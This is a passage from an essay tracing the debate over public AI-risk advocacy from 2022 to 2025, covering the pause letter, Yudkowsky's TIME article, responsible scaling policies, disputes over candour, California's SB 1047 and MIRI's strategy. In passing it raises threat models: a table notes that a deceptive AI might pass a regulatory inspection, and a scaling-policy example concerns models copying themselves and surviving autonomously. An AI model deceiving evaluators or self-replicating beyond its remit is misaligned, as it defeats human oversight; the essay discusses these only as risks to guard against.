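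Caution about the press had not prevented any of this, and it may have made matters worse, because many people first heard of effective altruism through the scandal. The collapse gave effective altruists a new reason to avoid publicity and made it more useful for other people to warn the public about AI. The best-known warnings of the next six months came from Yudkowsky, a letter by the Future of Life Institute and eminent scientists, and none of them appeared in the name of effective altruism.

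### ChatGPT and a podcast about cryptocurrency

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, less than three weeks after FTX's bankruptcy, and more than a million people tried it within days. Its release made two old arguments for discretion much weaker. The first was that warning the public would give away how powerful AI was, but OpenAI was now demonstrating that to anyone with a web browser. The second was that people would have to imagine a talking machine before they could worry about one, which was no longer true.

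Reluctance to go public persisted for a while. When somebody circulated a petition in the winter of 2022–23 to shut down Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, LessWrong readers heavily downvoted it.

On 20 February 2023, the cryptocurrency podcast Bankless released *We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky*. The hosts had planned to ask how AI would affect cryptocurrency, but they largely abandoned their remaining questions after Yudkowsky told them that a superintelligence would probably kill everyone and that nobody knew how to build one that wouldn't. He was on sabbatical after twenty years of work on the problem, and said AI had become powerful enough that he could say what he thought without people finding it incomprehensible.

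He asked listeners only not to speed AI up, and suggested that the few with an exceptional talent for computer security might try alignment. He gave himself and MIRI some credit that the world was not completely unaware of the danger, but did not know what people could do about it if more of them were told. He said that anyone hoping for a political solution had not understood the technical problem. He also made the insiders' case against the interview, which he expected would most likely do more harm than good by inspiring people with bad ideas, but he had come because he saw nothing better to try.

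### The pause letter

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Two weeks later the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted a pause that outsiders could verify, and they wanted governments to impose one if the companies refused. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules. The signatories also asked for regulators, tracking of large stocks of computing power, and legal liability for harm. *FLI open letter* (Stein-Perlman, 2023) includes the letter's text and many of the first reactions to it.

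The early signatories included the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, Elon Musk, Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award for his work on modern AI. The institute's 2015 letter had been mild, but in this one it asked whether people should build minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". Two days after publication, the institute stressed in *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it did not want to stop all AI research or have products already on sale withdrawn.

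On the EA Forum, several people who shared the institute's fears disliked the letter. Some thought it came too early and would look like crying wolf. One expected politicians to become far more willing to act in a few years, and didn't want to use up the movement's credibility on a proposal that nobody had thought through. Others complained that the institute had not verified signatures at first. One commenter suspected this was because the news had leaked early. Another asked whether worries about propaganda and jobs distracted from extinction.

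Musk's name caused particular trouble. He had set up the company X.AI on 9 March and was soon recruiting engineers for it, so the letter was easy to present as a losing competitor's attempt to delay the winner. One supporter asked whether effective altruists' recent wish to avoid compromised figures meant they could not endorse the letter as a group.

The letter's defenders argued that a perfect letter would never come. Chris Leong wrote that nobody could withdraw it now, and that it would be hard to get the same people to sign another. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller, who signed, argued that Americans, 4 per cent of the world's population, were imposing the risk on everyone else without their consent. His argument addressed a question that Bostrom and his colleagues had left open, whether the people an act would affect should have a vote on it.

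One commenter asked why specialists who had long expected such a moment did not have a better letter ready. Another, who was fairly new to the subject, guessed that the specialists had not prioritized public advocacy because they were unsure what to demand and preferred to speak to policymakers and researchers directly. Some central topics also depended on one or two extremely busy people. In 2017 Freitas-Groff's correspondents had told him to wait until there was something to ask for, but six years later there was still no agreed request.

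More than 30,000 people eventually signed the letter, according to the institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023). No leading company paused. Tegmark, who had organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected it to stop them and blamed a "race to the bottom" that trapped their executives. The letter did put the question of stopping AI on the front pages, which neither movement had attempted before.

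### Yudkowsky in TIME

On the day the letter became news, Yudkowsky published an article in TIME explaining why he had not signed it. He respected the signatories and thought a six-month pause was better than nothing, but believed they understated the danger and asked for too little. He wanted an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He wrote that countries should shut down the large chip clusters that companies used to train AI, track every such chip sold, and lower the limit on computing power as training methods improved. If a country outside the agreement built a forbidden data centre, he argued, the others should be willing to destroy it by airstrike, even at the risk of war.

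Five weeks earlier he had dismissed political solutions on Bankless. The article was less of a reversal than it looks, because he had also told the hosts how extreme an effective ban would have to be, and he was now asking for that ban.

The air strikes drew most of the criticism. Readers who had never heard of him could take the article as a call for violence. He had to explain that he meant governments enforcing a treaty, as they sometimes do with other weapons, and that he opposed attacks by individuals. Even people who wanted more public outreach were uncomfortable with the article. One of them wrote on LessWrong that it would have benefited from many proofreaders, and that the spring's campaigners had made avoidable mistakes because nobody coordinated them. The same writer had long avoided discussing AI with friends outside the technology industry, but when the subject finally came up,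 they agreed at once.

The sentence about air strikes, which an editor would probably have removed, followed from Yudkowsky's beliefs, because an unenforced ban gives little protection against a single defector. In April he discussed the article at the start of a four-hour interview, *Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023). MIRI soon made such public argument its main work. On LessWrong, one reader later credited Yudkowsky with having "smashed" the Overton window, though lc had argued for slowing AI a year earlier.

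### One sentence about extinction

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." Bengio signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton, who had recently left Google to speak freely about AI. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, who ran the three leading AI companies, also signed.

The statement's organisers avoided most of the complaints about the pause letter by leaving out jobs and propaganda and asking for no policy that anyone could call unworkable. As a result, a company could sign and carry on exactly as before. A later essay, *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, distinguishes people who want their own side to build superintelligence first, and safely, from people who want nobody to race for it. Both groups could agree with the statement, which established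 that respectable people could talk about extinction but left open what they should do about it.

Alexander had worried about losing the companies' friendship, but their leaders were now publicly endorsing the most frightening part of the argument. That doesn't refute him, since this time nobody was asking them to stop anything. None of the three had signed the pause letter, which had called for a pause in their work.

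### Too successful, too soon

Soon afterwards, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had helped build Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, warned on the EA Forum that the outreach might have succeeded too early. He praised the people who had done it and thought their work might prove necessary. But he believed that AI capable of causing extinction was most likely more than ten years away, and perhaps twenty or thirty, while news reports gave readers the impression it was imminent.

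He asked his colleagues to imagine that by 2028 AI has not caused human extinction. It has brought many benefits, along with the kinds of harm that researchers on bias and surveillance had predicted. People remember the panic of 2023 as they remember *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report whose warnings about scarce resources many came to regard as a false alarm. Politicians who risked their reputations on AI feel foolish. In this scenario, the real danger is only starting to approach, and the leaders whose help is most needed have become the hardest to persuade.

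Ó hÉigeartaigh therefore wanted advocates to say plainly that they did not know when the danger would arrive, and to explain why governments had to start early anyway. He advised them not to gloat about winning a debate they might lose again within five years. He also thought they should stop antagonising researchers who studied present harms, because those researchers might soon appear to have been right. He added that both groups also wanted outside testing, licences and legal liability for powerful AI. He suspected that most AI researchers still disagreed with the statement and would push back.

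Several readers thought that Ó hÉigeartaigh had misjudged how the public would react to a delay. They argued that even if dangerous AI was still twenty years off in 2023, AI would be doing astonishing things by 2033, and people would expect more. He called this plausible or even likely, and a strong reply to his worry. Another commenter thought visible progress might make people more complacent, because they would be using and enjoying AI every day and seeing no catastrophe. They could then conclude that the people who warned them had tried to hold back something wonderful and harmless.

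## Mid-2023 to 2024: the dispute over public advocacy

In September 2023, people who feared AI debated on the EA Forum whether to push for a pause. Most contributors wrote about whether a pause would work, but Holly Elmore wrote about who should be asking for one. In a post of 20 September, listed in the EA Forum's *AI Pause Debate (2023)*, she argued that effective altruists had neglected the public and should start campaigning. That month she also led a protest outside Meta's office in San Francisco.

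### Elmore's case for an outside game

Elmore came from animal advocacy and had not worked on AI safety until campaigning for a pause became possible. She placed tactics on a spectrum from inside (jobs at AI companies, quiet work in government) to outside (protests, open moral condemnation). She thought animal advocates were spread fairly evenly along their own version of the spectrum, whereas effective altruists worried about AI were nearly all at the inside end. In her view, this was because only inside tactics had a chance while most people dismissed extinction from AI as science fiction, and because those tactics suited a technically minded community. The first reason no longer held after ChatGPT, she thought, but people's habits had not changed.

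Several people told Elmore they would rather create "a Humane League for AI", modelled on an animal charity that persuades food companies to adopt welfare reforms. She pointed out that the Humane League holds protests. It also benefits from more radical groups such as Direct Action Everywhere, whose members might break into a factory farm at night, take some animals and film the rest. A company that fears this kind of attention has a reason to make a voluntary commitment to a more polite group. She also described how the Good Food Institute praised the meat producer Tyson Foods for investing in a clean-meat start-up while the Humane League was attacking Tyson on social media.

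Researchers use the term "radical flank effect" for the help or harm that a movement's more confrontational members do to its moderates. Elmore was counting on the effect to help, but since April people had been telling her they feared that AI companies would stop cooperating with safety researchers, or that clumsy newcomers would spoil relationships in Washington. She accepted that this could happen, but thought it was becoming less likely as more people formed their own opinions about AI and stopped treating everyone who worried about it as one group.

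One commenter said people had been less willing to listen to his arguments about animal welfare after "unreasonable" vegans swore at them. He wanted campaigners to follow Martin Luther King's example and stay considerate. Elmore agreed that friendly tactics should come first. She ruled out violence but not hostility, which she thought sometimes works when nothing else does.

The comparison with animal welfare has a weakness that neither of them discussed. Campaigners usually ask a food company for something it can afford, such as better housing for hens, and the company goes on selling eggs. A pause would stop an AI company from developing its main product. Elmore's comparison is therefore better evidence that protests could win smaller concessions, such as outside testing, than that they could win a pause.

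She did expect smaller concessions. If some people demanded a pause, licensing and monitoring would look moderate. Companies might beg independent evaluators to inspect their models, whereas evaluators at the time had to worry about losing access. She also welcomed delay for its own sake. American law requires federal agencies to assess the environmental effects of certain projects in advance, and the average assessment takes 3.4 years. A comparable delay for AI would be "a godsend", since some experts thought AI could threaten humanity's existence within five years.

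### Why "pause"

Elmore used "pause" to mean a worldwide, indefinite halt to developing the most powerful models until it was safe to continue. She chose the word partly because campaigners cannot control what happens to a message. "Align AI" needs a long explanation, and "regulate AI" could mean almost anything, but people who misunderstand "pause AI" will probably still want companies to slow down. The word also shifted the burden of proof from critics, who had been expected to show that the systems were dangerous, to companies, which would have to show that they were safe.

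Elmore's approach addressed the Centre for Effective Altruism's worry about fidelity. She looked for an idea simple enough to be understood even through a bad medium, rather than a medium that could convey a complicated idea accurately. Her approach also addressed the objection, which Freitas-Groff had heard in 2017, that there was nothing yet to ask for. She argued that campaigners only have to show what the public wants a law to achieve, because legislators will rewrite the details anyway.

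She considered party politics the most serious drawback. She imagined Donald Trump announcing that he wanted to "Pause AI" and his opponents rejecting the idea overnight. She saw little anyone could do about this beyond building a broad coalition, and expected AI to become political whether or not effective altruists took part. If they stayed out, the public would hear about AI from the companies and politicians with other aims.

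### What the other contributors feared

Scott Alexander summarised the debate in *Pause For Thought* (2023) and sorted the opinions into five groups. All the participants thought AI was dangerous, but they could not agree on what a pause was. The organisers could not find anyone to defend the six-month halt that the Future of Life Institute had requested in its March letter, although many participants had signed the letter.

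| Position | What would happen | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Simple pause | Companies stop now for six months or somewhat longer | Chips keep improving, so AI may leap forward afterwards, and careless rivals catch up |
| Surgical pause | The leaders stop just before AI becomes dangerous, for as long as their lead lasts | Nobody may know when that is, or how big the lead is |
| Regulatory pause | Work stops until an agency can inspect powerful new models | An AI that deceives people might pass the inspection |
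| Total stop | Governments ban further progress for as long as they can | Eventually a laptop may be enough to train a dangerous system |
| No pause | Companies carry on | Safety research has to keep up |

A slogan that covers four of these positions can unite a crowd, but the crowd may split when a legislature asks what it wants. Alexander thought short, carefully planned pauses could help a lot, but he feared a permanent one. He put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe or severe decline within a century at more than 50 per cent if nobody ever built AI.

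Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, opposed any pause. She argued that safety researchers learn by testing ideas on the latest models, and that before they had such models, they had produced mostly speculation. She also argued that a realistic pause would leave out some countries and would not cover chips. She estimated the size of the overhang that had worried some of Grace's readers. If chip performance per dollar kept doubling every two and a half years, companies could buy 16 times as much computing power for the same money after ten years, and 256 times as much after twenty. She also thought that any government strong enough to enforce a worldwide ban might become a permanent tyranny. Alexander considered that worry silly, since international treaties usually fail by being too weak.

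Belrose objects to a pause itself, however people win it. An anonymous researcher at a major AI company made the most direct attack on Elmore's method. The researcher agreed that public pressure would get more done, and called this a huge advantage, but expected it to get the wrong things done. Companies would favor safety work that looks good to outsiders over the most useful work, which is technical and hard to explain. In the extreme case, public relations staff would replace the safety teams. Governments would face the same pressure, and the researcher cited plastic straw bans and opposition to nuclear power as the kind of policy environmental campaigning had produced.

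The researcher also imagined the public turning against training AI on people's judgements of its answers, a method that some safety researchers had criticised. Legislators might then restrict the method so heavily that companies switched to letting AI systems improve themselves, which the researcher thought would be much more dangerous.

This argument depends on how good the companies' safety work would be without public pressure. The researcher believed that the best alignment research happened inside the companies and that their leaders cared at least somewhat about safety. Elmore believed that companies had no reason except benevolence to do what safety advocates asked, which would mean that public pressure put less good work at risk.

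The two were closer on other points. The researcher thought that campaigners who did address the public would have to ask for some kind of pause, because anything else was too complicated. The researcher was also glad that Elmore had chosen Meta as a target, because earlier protests had targeted the companies that took safety most seriously, which could have put those companies at a disadvantage.

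Another forum writer suggested that AI campaigners copy the opponents of housing development. England's most successful such group calls itself the Campaign to Protect Rural England, not Pause Housebuilding, and asks for conditions that sound reasonable but are hard to meet. AI campaigners could likewise demand safety audits, ethics reviews and compensation for people who lose their jobs. A commenter replied that opponents of genetically modified crops and nuclear power had done well by attacking the technology openly, though California would soon try the mild approach.

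### Promises to stop later

Many insiders preferred a conditional pause, in which companies agree in advance on what would make them stop. On 26 September 2023 ARC Evals, an evaluation group later renamed METR, published the best-known version in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*. Under such a policy, a company states what level of AI ability it can handle safely with its current protections, and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to release or build more powerful models until those protections improve. Anthropic had adopted a policy of this kind a week earlier.

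The anonymous researcher gave an example of how one might work. Evaluators break the task of an AI copying itself and surviving on its own into smaller tasks. If a model can do 80 per cent of these with 80 per cent reliability, the company stops until it can show that the danger will not arise. More people can agree to such an arrangement because nobody has to give up anything they are already doing, but the company writes the conditions and usually judges whether it has met them.

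The policies' defenders did not claim the policies were enough. METR expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient. Paul Christiano, who had founded ARC Evals' parent organisation, wrote in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023) that they were no substitute for regulation. He thought a very good policy, properly carried out, might reduce the risk tenfold, because clear signs of dangerous abilities would probably appear before a catastrophe. A commenter called that figure wild, arguing that much depends on how hard alignment turns out to be, which no company policy can change.

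Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, called scaling policies "pauses done right". He was glad that people campaigning for a pause were building public support for regulation, but he thought they had no coherent policy to offer. He wanted them to campaign for good scaling policies, which needed public support to survive. One critic answered that defenders of scaling policies would describe an ideal version, with precise tests and firm promises, and politicians would wrongly assume that companies' actual policies were like that.

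### Whether moderation is a kind of lying

On 24 October Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, who ran the AI company Conjecture, accused the insiders of dishonesty. The two said they had talked to many people who privately thought all progress towards human-level AI should stop, but publicly backed milder measures because they considered a stop unachievable and did not want to seem extreme. Leahy and Alfour argued that people who conceal an opinion are lying, whatever their motive, if they can expect this to mislead others.

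Their practical complaint was that when they asked politicians for a halt, they heard that most of the AI safety community disagreed with them and had found an acceptable way to continue. Dario Amodei had used Anthropic's scaling policy to present a moratorium as the most extreme version of an extreme position. "If you feel stuck in the Overton window," they wrote, "it is because YOU ARE the Overton window." They argued that each person who kept quiet to look reasonable made a halt look less reasonable for everyone else.

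In the most popular reply, a commenter accused them of stretching the word "lying" to win the argument. The commenter argued that someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can campaign for $15 because it might pass, and deceives nobody unless they hide their preference for $20. The commenter said the same of someone who wants to stop AI and campaigns for scaling policies.

This reply separates two questions that Leahy and Alfour had treated as one. Campaigning for a compromise is a tactical choice. Honesty becomes an issue when people let others believe that the compromise is all they want, especially when someone asks them directly.

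Another commenter cited such a case, Sam Altman's testimony to the US Senate in May 2023. Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Altman's statement that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, then turned to AI's effect on jobs, and Altman answered about jobs. The psychologist Gary Marcus, testifying beside him, told the senators that Altman had not stated his worst fear. Altman then said he feared causing "significant harm to the world". The commenter called this a lie of omission. The testimony is a much better example of concealment than Christiano's support for scaling policies, because a senator had raised the subject and Altman was under oath.

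Someone else asked whether most people at Open Philanthropy or on the companies' safety teams really believed that AI progress should stop. If they did not, Leahy and Alfour were treating ordinary disagreement as dishonesty. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether people disagree with them or are hiding what they believe, and accusing people of lying is not a good way to find out.

A few of those accused of silence responded by stating their views publicly. Leahy and Alfour had written that "the loudest silence" was Christiano's, but he published a post the same day. In it he said that a lasting, global, properly enforced pause that included chips would reduce the risk more than even very good scaling policies. He also thought such a pause would be hard to achieve and costly, and he did not want it to be the only option.

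Three days later Holden Karnofsky published *We're Not Ready* (2023). He wrote that if everyone shared his views, the world would stop improving general AI and building the chips for it, possibly for decades. He put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI between 10 and 90 per cent if companies built such systems soon and in the current way. He also disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and through her had a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI.

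Karnofsky still preferred to work on scaling policies, because people who thought the danger was distant, manageable or less important than competition with China could support them too. He also thought a campaign for a full pause might produce only a partial one. He thought an American law against training larger models would probably be good if the public broadly supported it, even if enforcement was weak at first. He thought a pause by presidential order, which the next president would probably cancel, would be bad. He had little confidence in either judgement. He added in a footnote that somebody should be trying to mobilise the public, if only to learn how feasible it was.

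So by the end of October Karnofsky had met the demand for honesty without changing his tactics. His example suggests that insiders could often have been franker without giving up their compromises. But he did not need a job in a Senate office, and candour might have harmed a junior official more. Not all commenters were satisfied. One wondered how much his marriage had influenced his conclusion, and another asked why he and Open Philanthropy had been so quiet since the release of GPT-4, given that he could influence where hundreds of millions of dollars went.

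### Politico and the fellows in Congress

Politico also investigated this funding. "How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington", by Brendan Bordelon, published on 13 October 2023, reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of fellows who worked on AI in congressional offices, government departments and think tanks. The non-profit Horizon Institute for Public Service placed them there. Critics told Bordelon that the network was drawing legislators' attention to speculative catastrophes and away from present harms such as bias. They also said that the licensing rules its members tended to favour would protect leading companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, with which Open Philanthropy had close ties.

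Horizon and Open Philanthropy replied that Horizon selected its fellows independently and did not train them to promote any particular policy. Outside organisations had long paid for fellows in Congress, and in December Politico reported that Google, Microsoft and other technology companies were helping to fund AI fellows there through a scientific association. The October article did not show that any fellow had broken a rule.

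The arrangement was still easy to present as a plot, because its supporters had said little to the public about extinction. A reader who first encountered them in Politico learned at once that a billionaire was paying for advisers, that the advisers' backers held an alarming belief, and that hardly anyone had mentioned either. Three weeks earlier, Elmore had warned that inside work could look insincere, or like an attempt at "regulatory capture", in which an industry gains control of its regulators. People find it strange that someone would help build a technology in order to protect them from it.

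Public support would have changed whom the fellows appeared to represent, even though Open Philanthropy would still have funded them. A legislator whose constituents are writing letters about AI has an obvious reason to hire somebody who understands it. Few constituents were writing in 2023, so Open Philanthropy's money was the most visible explanation for the fellows' hiring.

Hostile coverage also encouraged more discretion. On the EA Forum, an Open Philanthropy employee writing in a personal capacity accepted that the foundation had explained too little about which public campaigns it would fund. The employee said that an increasingly adversarial environment limited how open the foundation could be without undermining its partners. It had supported some policy advocacy, including work by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, and was slowly hiring staff who could evaluate more of it.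 The employee was unsure about PauseAI, liking its efforts to raise awareness but worrying that activists sometimes overstated their claims. These remarks are some of the clearest evidence of why a funder hesitated over public campaigns. The reasons were too few staff, doubts about quality and fear of a backlash, and there was no general rule against campaigning.

### MIRI gives up on research as its main hope

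MIRI announced in January 2024 that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. Its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, explained that MIRI's leaders now thought it very unlikely that anyone would solve alignment in time, and that the public's response to warnings had surprised them. Yudkowsky's article in TIME had been the magazine's most visited page for a week, and many non-specialists had reacted sensibly when they first heard about the danger. At a Senate forum that Bourgon attended, the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened by asking the guests for their probability of doom.

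Yudkowsky had rejected political strategies in 2008 largely because he thought majorities were too hard to win over. MIRI had now revised that estimate slightly. Bourgon wrote that such efforts seemed "very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan MIRI knew of seemed even less likely to. The institute wanted an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Failing that, it wanted governments to build an "off switch", the legal and technical capacity to stop dangerous projects if they later decided to.

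In a footnote to the announcement, MIRI's Lisa Thiergart, who shared the organization's fears, objected to the overall choice. She accepted a short-term push for regulation, but thought MIRI was better at research than at politics and should keep a substantial focus on research. She thought the field mainly lacked technical arguments, preferably based on experiments, that could persuade government scientists, regulators and decision-makers in the companies. She expected influencing those people to achieve more than hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years.

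A commenter raised a different problem. If MIRI told everyone that alignment was extremely hard, and the next few years brought progress, or what looked to most people like progress, MIRI would lose the credibility it needed to warn about anything else. A defender of MIRI replied that people ought to trust it less if it turned out to be wrong. That answer is honest, but it doesn't address the case where the progress is an illusion and MIRI loses trust without having been wrong.

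### A strategy without compromise

In May 2024 Gretta Duleba, who managed MIRI's communications, stated the objective in three words: "Shut it Down". MIRI wanted to reach legislators and their advisers above all, and the general public because elected politicians want to please voters. Several people had advised Duleba to be more diplomatic, stay well within the Overton window and save up credibility. She wrote that MIRI had considered this and decided against it for three reasons:

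- Many other organisations were already bargaining and building coalitions. Their staff often agreed with MIRI in private and said something weaker in public, so nobody was filling the candid role.
- Audiences were tired of political performance and could tell when someone was manipulating them.
- Legislators would pass a strong enough law only if they understood that misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, including their own children. A compromise would not save anyone.

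The last reason follows from how dangerous MIRI thinks AI is. People who believe that each safety measure removes part of the risk can see a weak law as worth having. MIRI believed that only a worldwide halt would prevent extinction, so it saw little value in a weak law and some danger that legislators would feel they had dealt with the problem. Karnofsky and MIRI could therefore agree that the world should pause and still recommend opposite ways of talking about it.

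MIRI refused to compromise, but it left protests and grass-roots organising to others, saying it had no particular talent for them. Some of its staff joined protests as individuals. MIRI planned a new website, a short book for general readers and a detailed online reference. It also asked people who had known about the danger for years, but had discussed it only with other insiders, to try talking to their friends and families.

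MIRI found it difficult to speak plainly to the public. In *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap*, Mitchell Howe, whom MIRI had hired as a writer that April, describes a year of false starts. Senior staff knew the many ways clever people misunderstand MIRI's arguments, while the new writers had taught ordinary audiences, and each group doubted that the other's approach would work. The website missed its planned launch dates in 2024. Howe reports that some of the team were disappointed by how little they published, and that the team meant to publish sooner in 2025, even when not fully satisfied with the work. So at the end of 2024, there was still very little evidence on whether MIRI's candour persuaded anyone.

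### California's SB 1047

California meanwhile tested the moderate approach. In September 2023 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 294, an outline bill on AI safety that used the phrase "responsible scaling". The anonymous researcher in the pause debate cited the bill as evidence that quiet advocacy to policymakers was already working. Wiener introduced the full bill, SB 1047, in February 2024. The Center for AI Safety's political arm co-sponsored it, which in California means helping to develop and promote a bill.

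SB 1047 would have regulated AI development without pausing it. Its later versions applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than a set amount of computing power. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, submit to outside audits and protect employees who reported dangers. The bill addressed "critical harms", such as attacks with biological weapons or cyberattacks that did at least $500 million of damage. It was not framed in terms of extinction, and a legislator could vote for it without having an opinion on superintelligence.

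Critics brought up extinction anyway. Investors and some prominent AI researchers said the bill rested on science fiction, would harm start-ups and would discourage companies from giving their models away. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. OpenAI's leaders had called for regulation the year before, but the company now argued that such rules should come from the federal government. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, also opposed the bill.

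In August, after criticism from Anthropic and others, Wiener dropped a proposed new state agency and the threat of prosecution for perjury, and limited the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Amodei then wrote to the governor, Gavin Newsom, that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not endorse it. Hinton, Bengio, Musk and the actors' union supported the bill. Both houses passed it by wide margins, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

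Newsom wrote that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. He did not complain that its supporters were alarmists. If he meant what he wrote, he would have had the same objection to a blunter bill that still covered only the largest models, and if he was mainly worried about an industry important to California, milder wording was unlikely to save the bill.

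The moderate approach got SB 1047, a bill written with the help of people who feared extinction, through the legislature in California, where most of the leading AI companies are based, and one of those companies came close to endorsing it. A demand to shut AI down would almost certainly not have got that far in 2024. But the bill's mild wording neither kept the argument about doom out of the debate nor won over most of the industry. It also gave ordinary voters little reason to feel strongly, so Newsom could expect a veto to do him little political harm. Elmore had argued that politicians need pressure from constituents to stand up to an industry's lobbyists, and the bill's supporters had not built much of it by the time the bill reached Newsom. Nate Soares of MIRI later cited the bill as a reason to say openly what its supporters feared.

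## 2025: the case for blunt speech and the case against a mass movement

At a dinner in late 2024, Nate Soares, MIRI's president, urged the other guests to tell an elected official their real worries about AI. The boldest worry anyone raised was that future systems might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied that his own worries were much bigger. He feared that AI able to improve itself could wipe humanity out, and that this might start within three years.

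Soares told the story the following summer in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, where he accused many people who understood the danger, especially those in Washington, of cowardice. He argued that listeners will treat the belief that AI could kill everyone as shameful if the speaker sounds ashamed of it, and are more likely to take it seriously if the speaker presents it as an obvious and serious threat. He also thought that modest requests arouse suspicion, because "people can often tell when you're being fishy," and someone who expects everybody to die but asks only for annual reports seems to be hiding something.

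He used "courage" to mean naming the problem one actually fears, which a person can do politely. In his examples in the comments, someone who thinks superintelligence is the urgent danger lacks courage if they tell a legislator that we can all agree terrorists shouldn't get biological weapons. An AI company's employee can show courage by admitting that ideally every such company, including their own, would shut down.

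In 2023, Leahy and Alfour had attacked this kind of reticence mainly as dishonest. Soares claimed it also didn't work. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, part of the online supplement to his book with Yudkowsky, he added that measures against deepfakes or bioterrorism do little to stop superintelligence. He doubted there was time to lead people gradually from familiar problems to superintelligence.

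### Praise for a blunt book

Soares's main new evidence was the response to advance copies of that book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). He and Yudkowsky had approached seven national security professionals. Five praised it strongly, a sixth gave qualified support, and the seventh said they had no time. This was much more support than Soares had expected. People only remotely connected to the two, such as the economist Ben Bernanke and the actor Stephen Fry, also tended to respond warmly.

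Soares acknowledged that this evidence was selective. Few of the famous people he emailed without an introduction replied. Most people who worked in AI and most elected officials declined to comment. Some members of Congress praised the book privately, but none would endorse it in public. He and his colleagues had tried to record every approach in a table, but it "quickly devolved into chaos", so nobody can calculate an overall success rate.

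The endorsements also vary in strength. Jon Wolfsthal, a former White House adviser on national security, found the case for near-certain annihilation compelling. Suzanne Spaulding, formerly of the Department of Homeland Security, wrote only that the issue was incredibly serious and demanded attention. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's AI centre, doubted that AI was on course to cause extinction, but thought the proposals deserved serious consideration.

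This is good evidence that respectable people will publicly endorse a very blunt book, but weaker evidence that they accept its conclusion. It can't show that bluntness works better than moderation, because nobody sent the same seven people a moderate book. The official at the dinner had feared superintelligence before anyone spoke, so that story shows that the guests had misjudged him, not that plain speaking changed his mind.

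### Two readings of a vetoed bill

Soares had advised the people drafting SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, to say explicitly that AI threatened extinction and to regulate accordingly. A friend of his who had helped draft the bill thought events had proved this advice wrong. The friend believed that the bill had been slightly too controversial and that a weaker one might have become law.

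Soares drew the opposite lesson. He pointed to Senator Ted Cruz, who said regulation would put America behind China, and to J.D. Vance, who said it would protect established companies from newcomers. Neither seemed to realise that anyone was trying to prevent extinction. They thought the issue was how to regulate an ordinary young industry, and Soares believed the bill's supporters had given them little reason to think otherwise.

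He conceded that the evidence fit both readings. He also made the bill sound weaker than it was by saying it more or less required annual safety reports and leaving out its audits and shutdown rule.

A commenter on *A case for courage* argued that a stronger bill would have been easier to attack, and could not see any opponents who would have switched to supporting it, certainly not the AI companies and investors who lobbied against the actual bill. Soares replied that, as he remembered it, he had expected a franker bill to be less likely to pass but better for the public conversation. He acknowledged that hindsight might have biased his memory.

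So he and his friend had partly different aims. The friend's advice was probably better for passing a law in California in 2024. But the mild bill failed anyway, and legislators might at least have learned from a frank bill what its supporters feared, even if it had failed too.

The friend later said that the book's endorsements were "slightly breaking" their idea of where the Overton window was, but was still unsure about SB 1047, because candour that works in 2025 might not have worked in 2023. The commenter thought the window had moved almost entirely because AI had improved. Soares replied that congressional staff had been receptive since the summer of 2023, and he gave much of the credit to people who had spoken to them bluntly. His own meetings can't show which explanation is right, because AI was improving throughout that period.

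### Confidence, certainty and blame

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, agreed that people shouldn't sound ashamed of their views, but he disliked hearing someone treat a contentious claim as obvious, because the listener starts to wonder whether the speaker is an ideologue or thinks the listener is stupid. He recommended stating fears plainly while acknowledging that they may sound surprising. Soares largely accepted this.

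A harder objection came from a commenter who put the danger closer to 25 per cent than to 90. The commenter could not honestly say "this is ridiculous and should stop", because a badly designed halt might make things worse. Iranian leftists had said the Shah's regime was ridiculous and should stop, and it did, but much depended on what replaced it. Someone who holds this view will sound hesitant even when being completely frank, so the hesitation doesn't show a lack of nerve.

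Another participant replied that such people often tell outsiders that stopping AI is naive, without adding that they would stop it if they could. The objector admitted to having sometimes done this and was trying to add that point more often.

One commenter had tested the indirect approach during about a year at PauseAI. The theory was that people who joined for other reasons would later come to care about extinction risk, as people who give up meat for the environment often come to care about animals. PauseAI got its material into Artists Against Generative AI, a Facebook group of 80,000 people, but received no response. Some media work on copyright also attracted little attention. The commenter now wanted extinction "front-and-centre" in everything PauseAI did. The artists might have ignored a message about extinction too, but few advocates of the indirect approach had tested it even this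 much.

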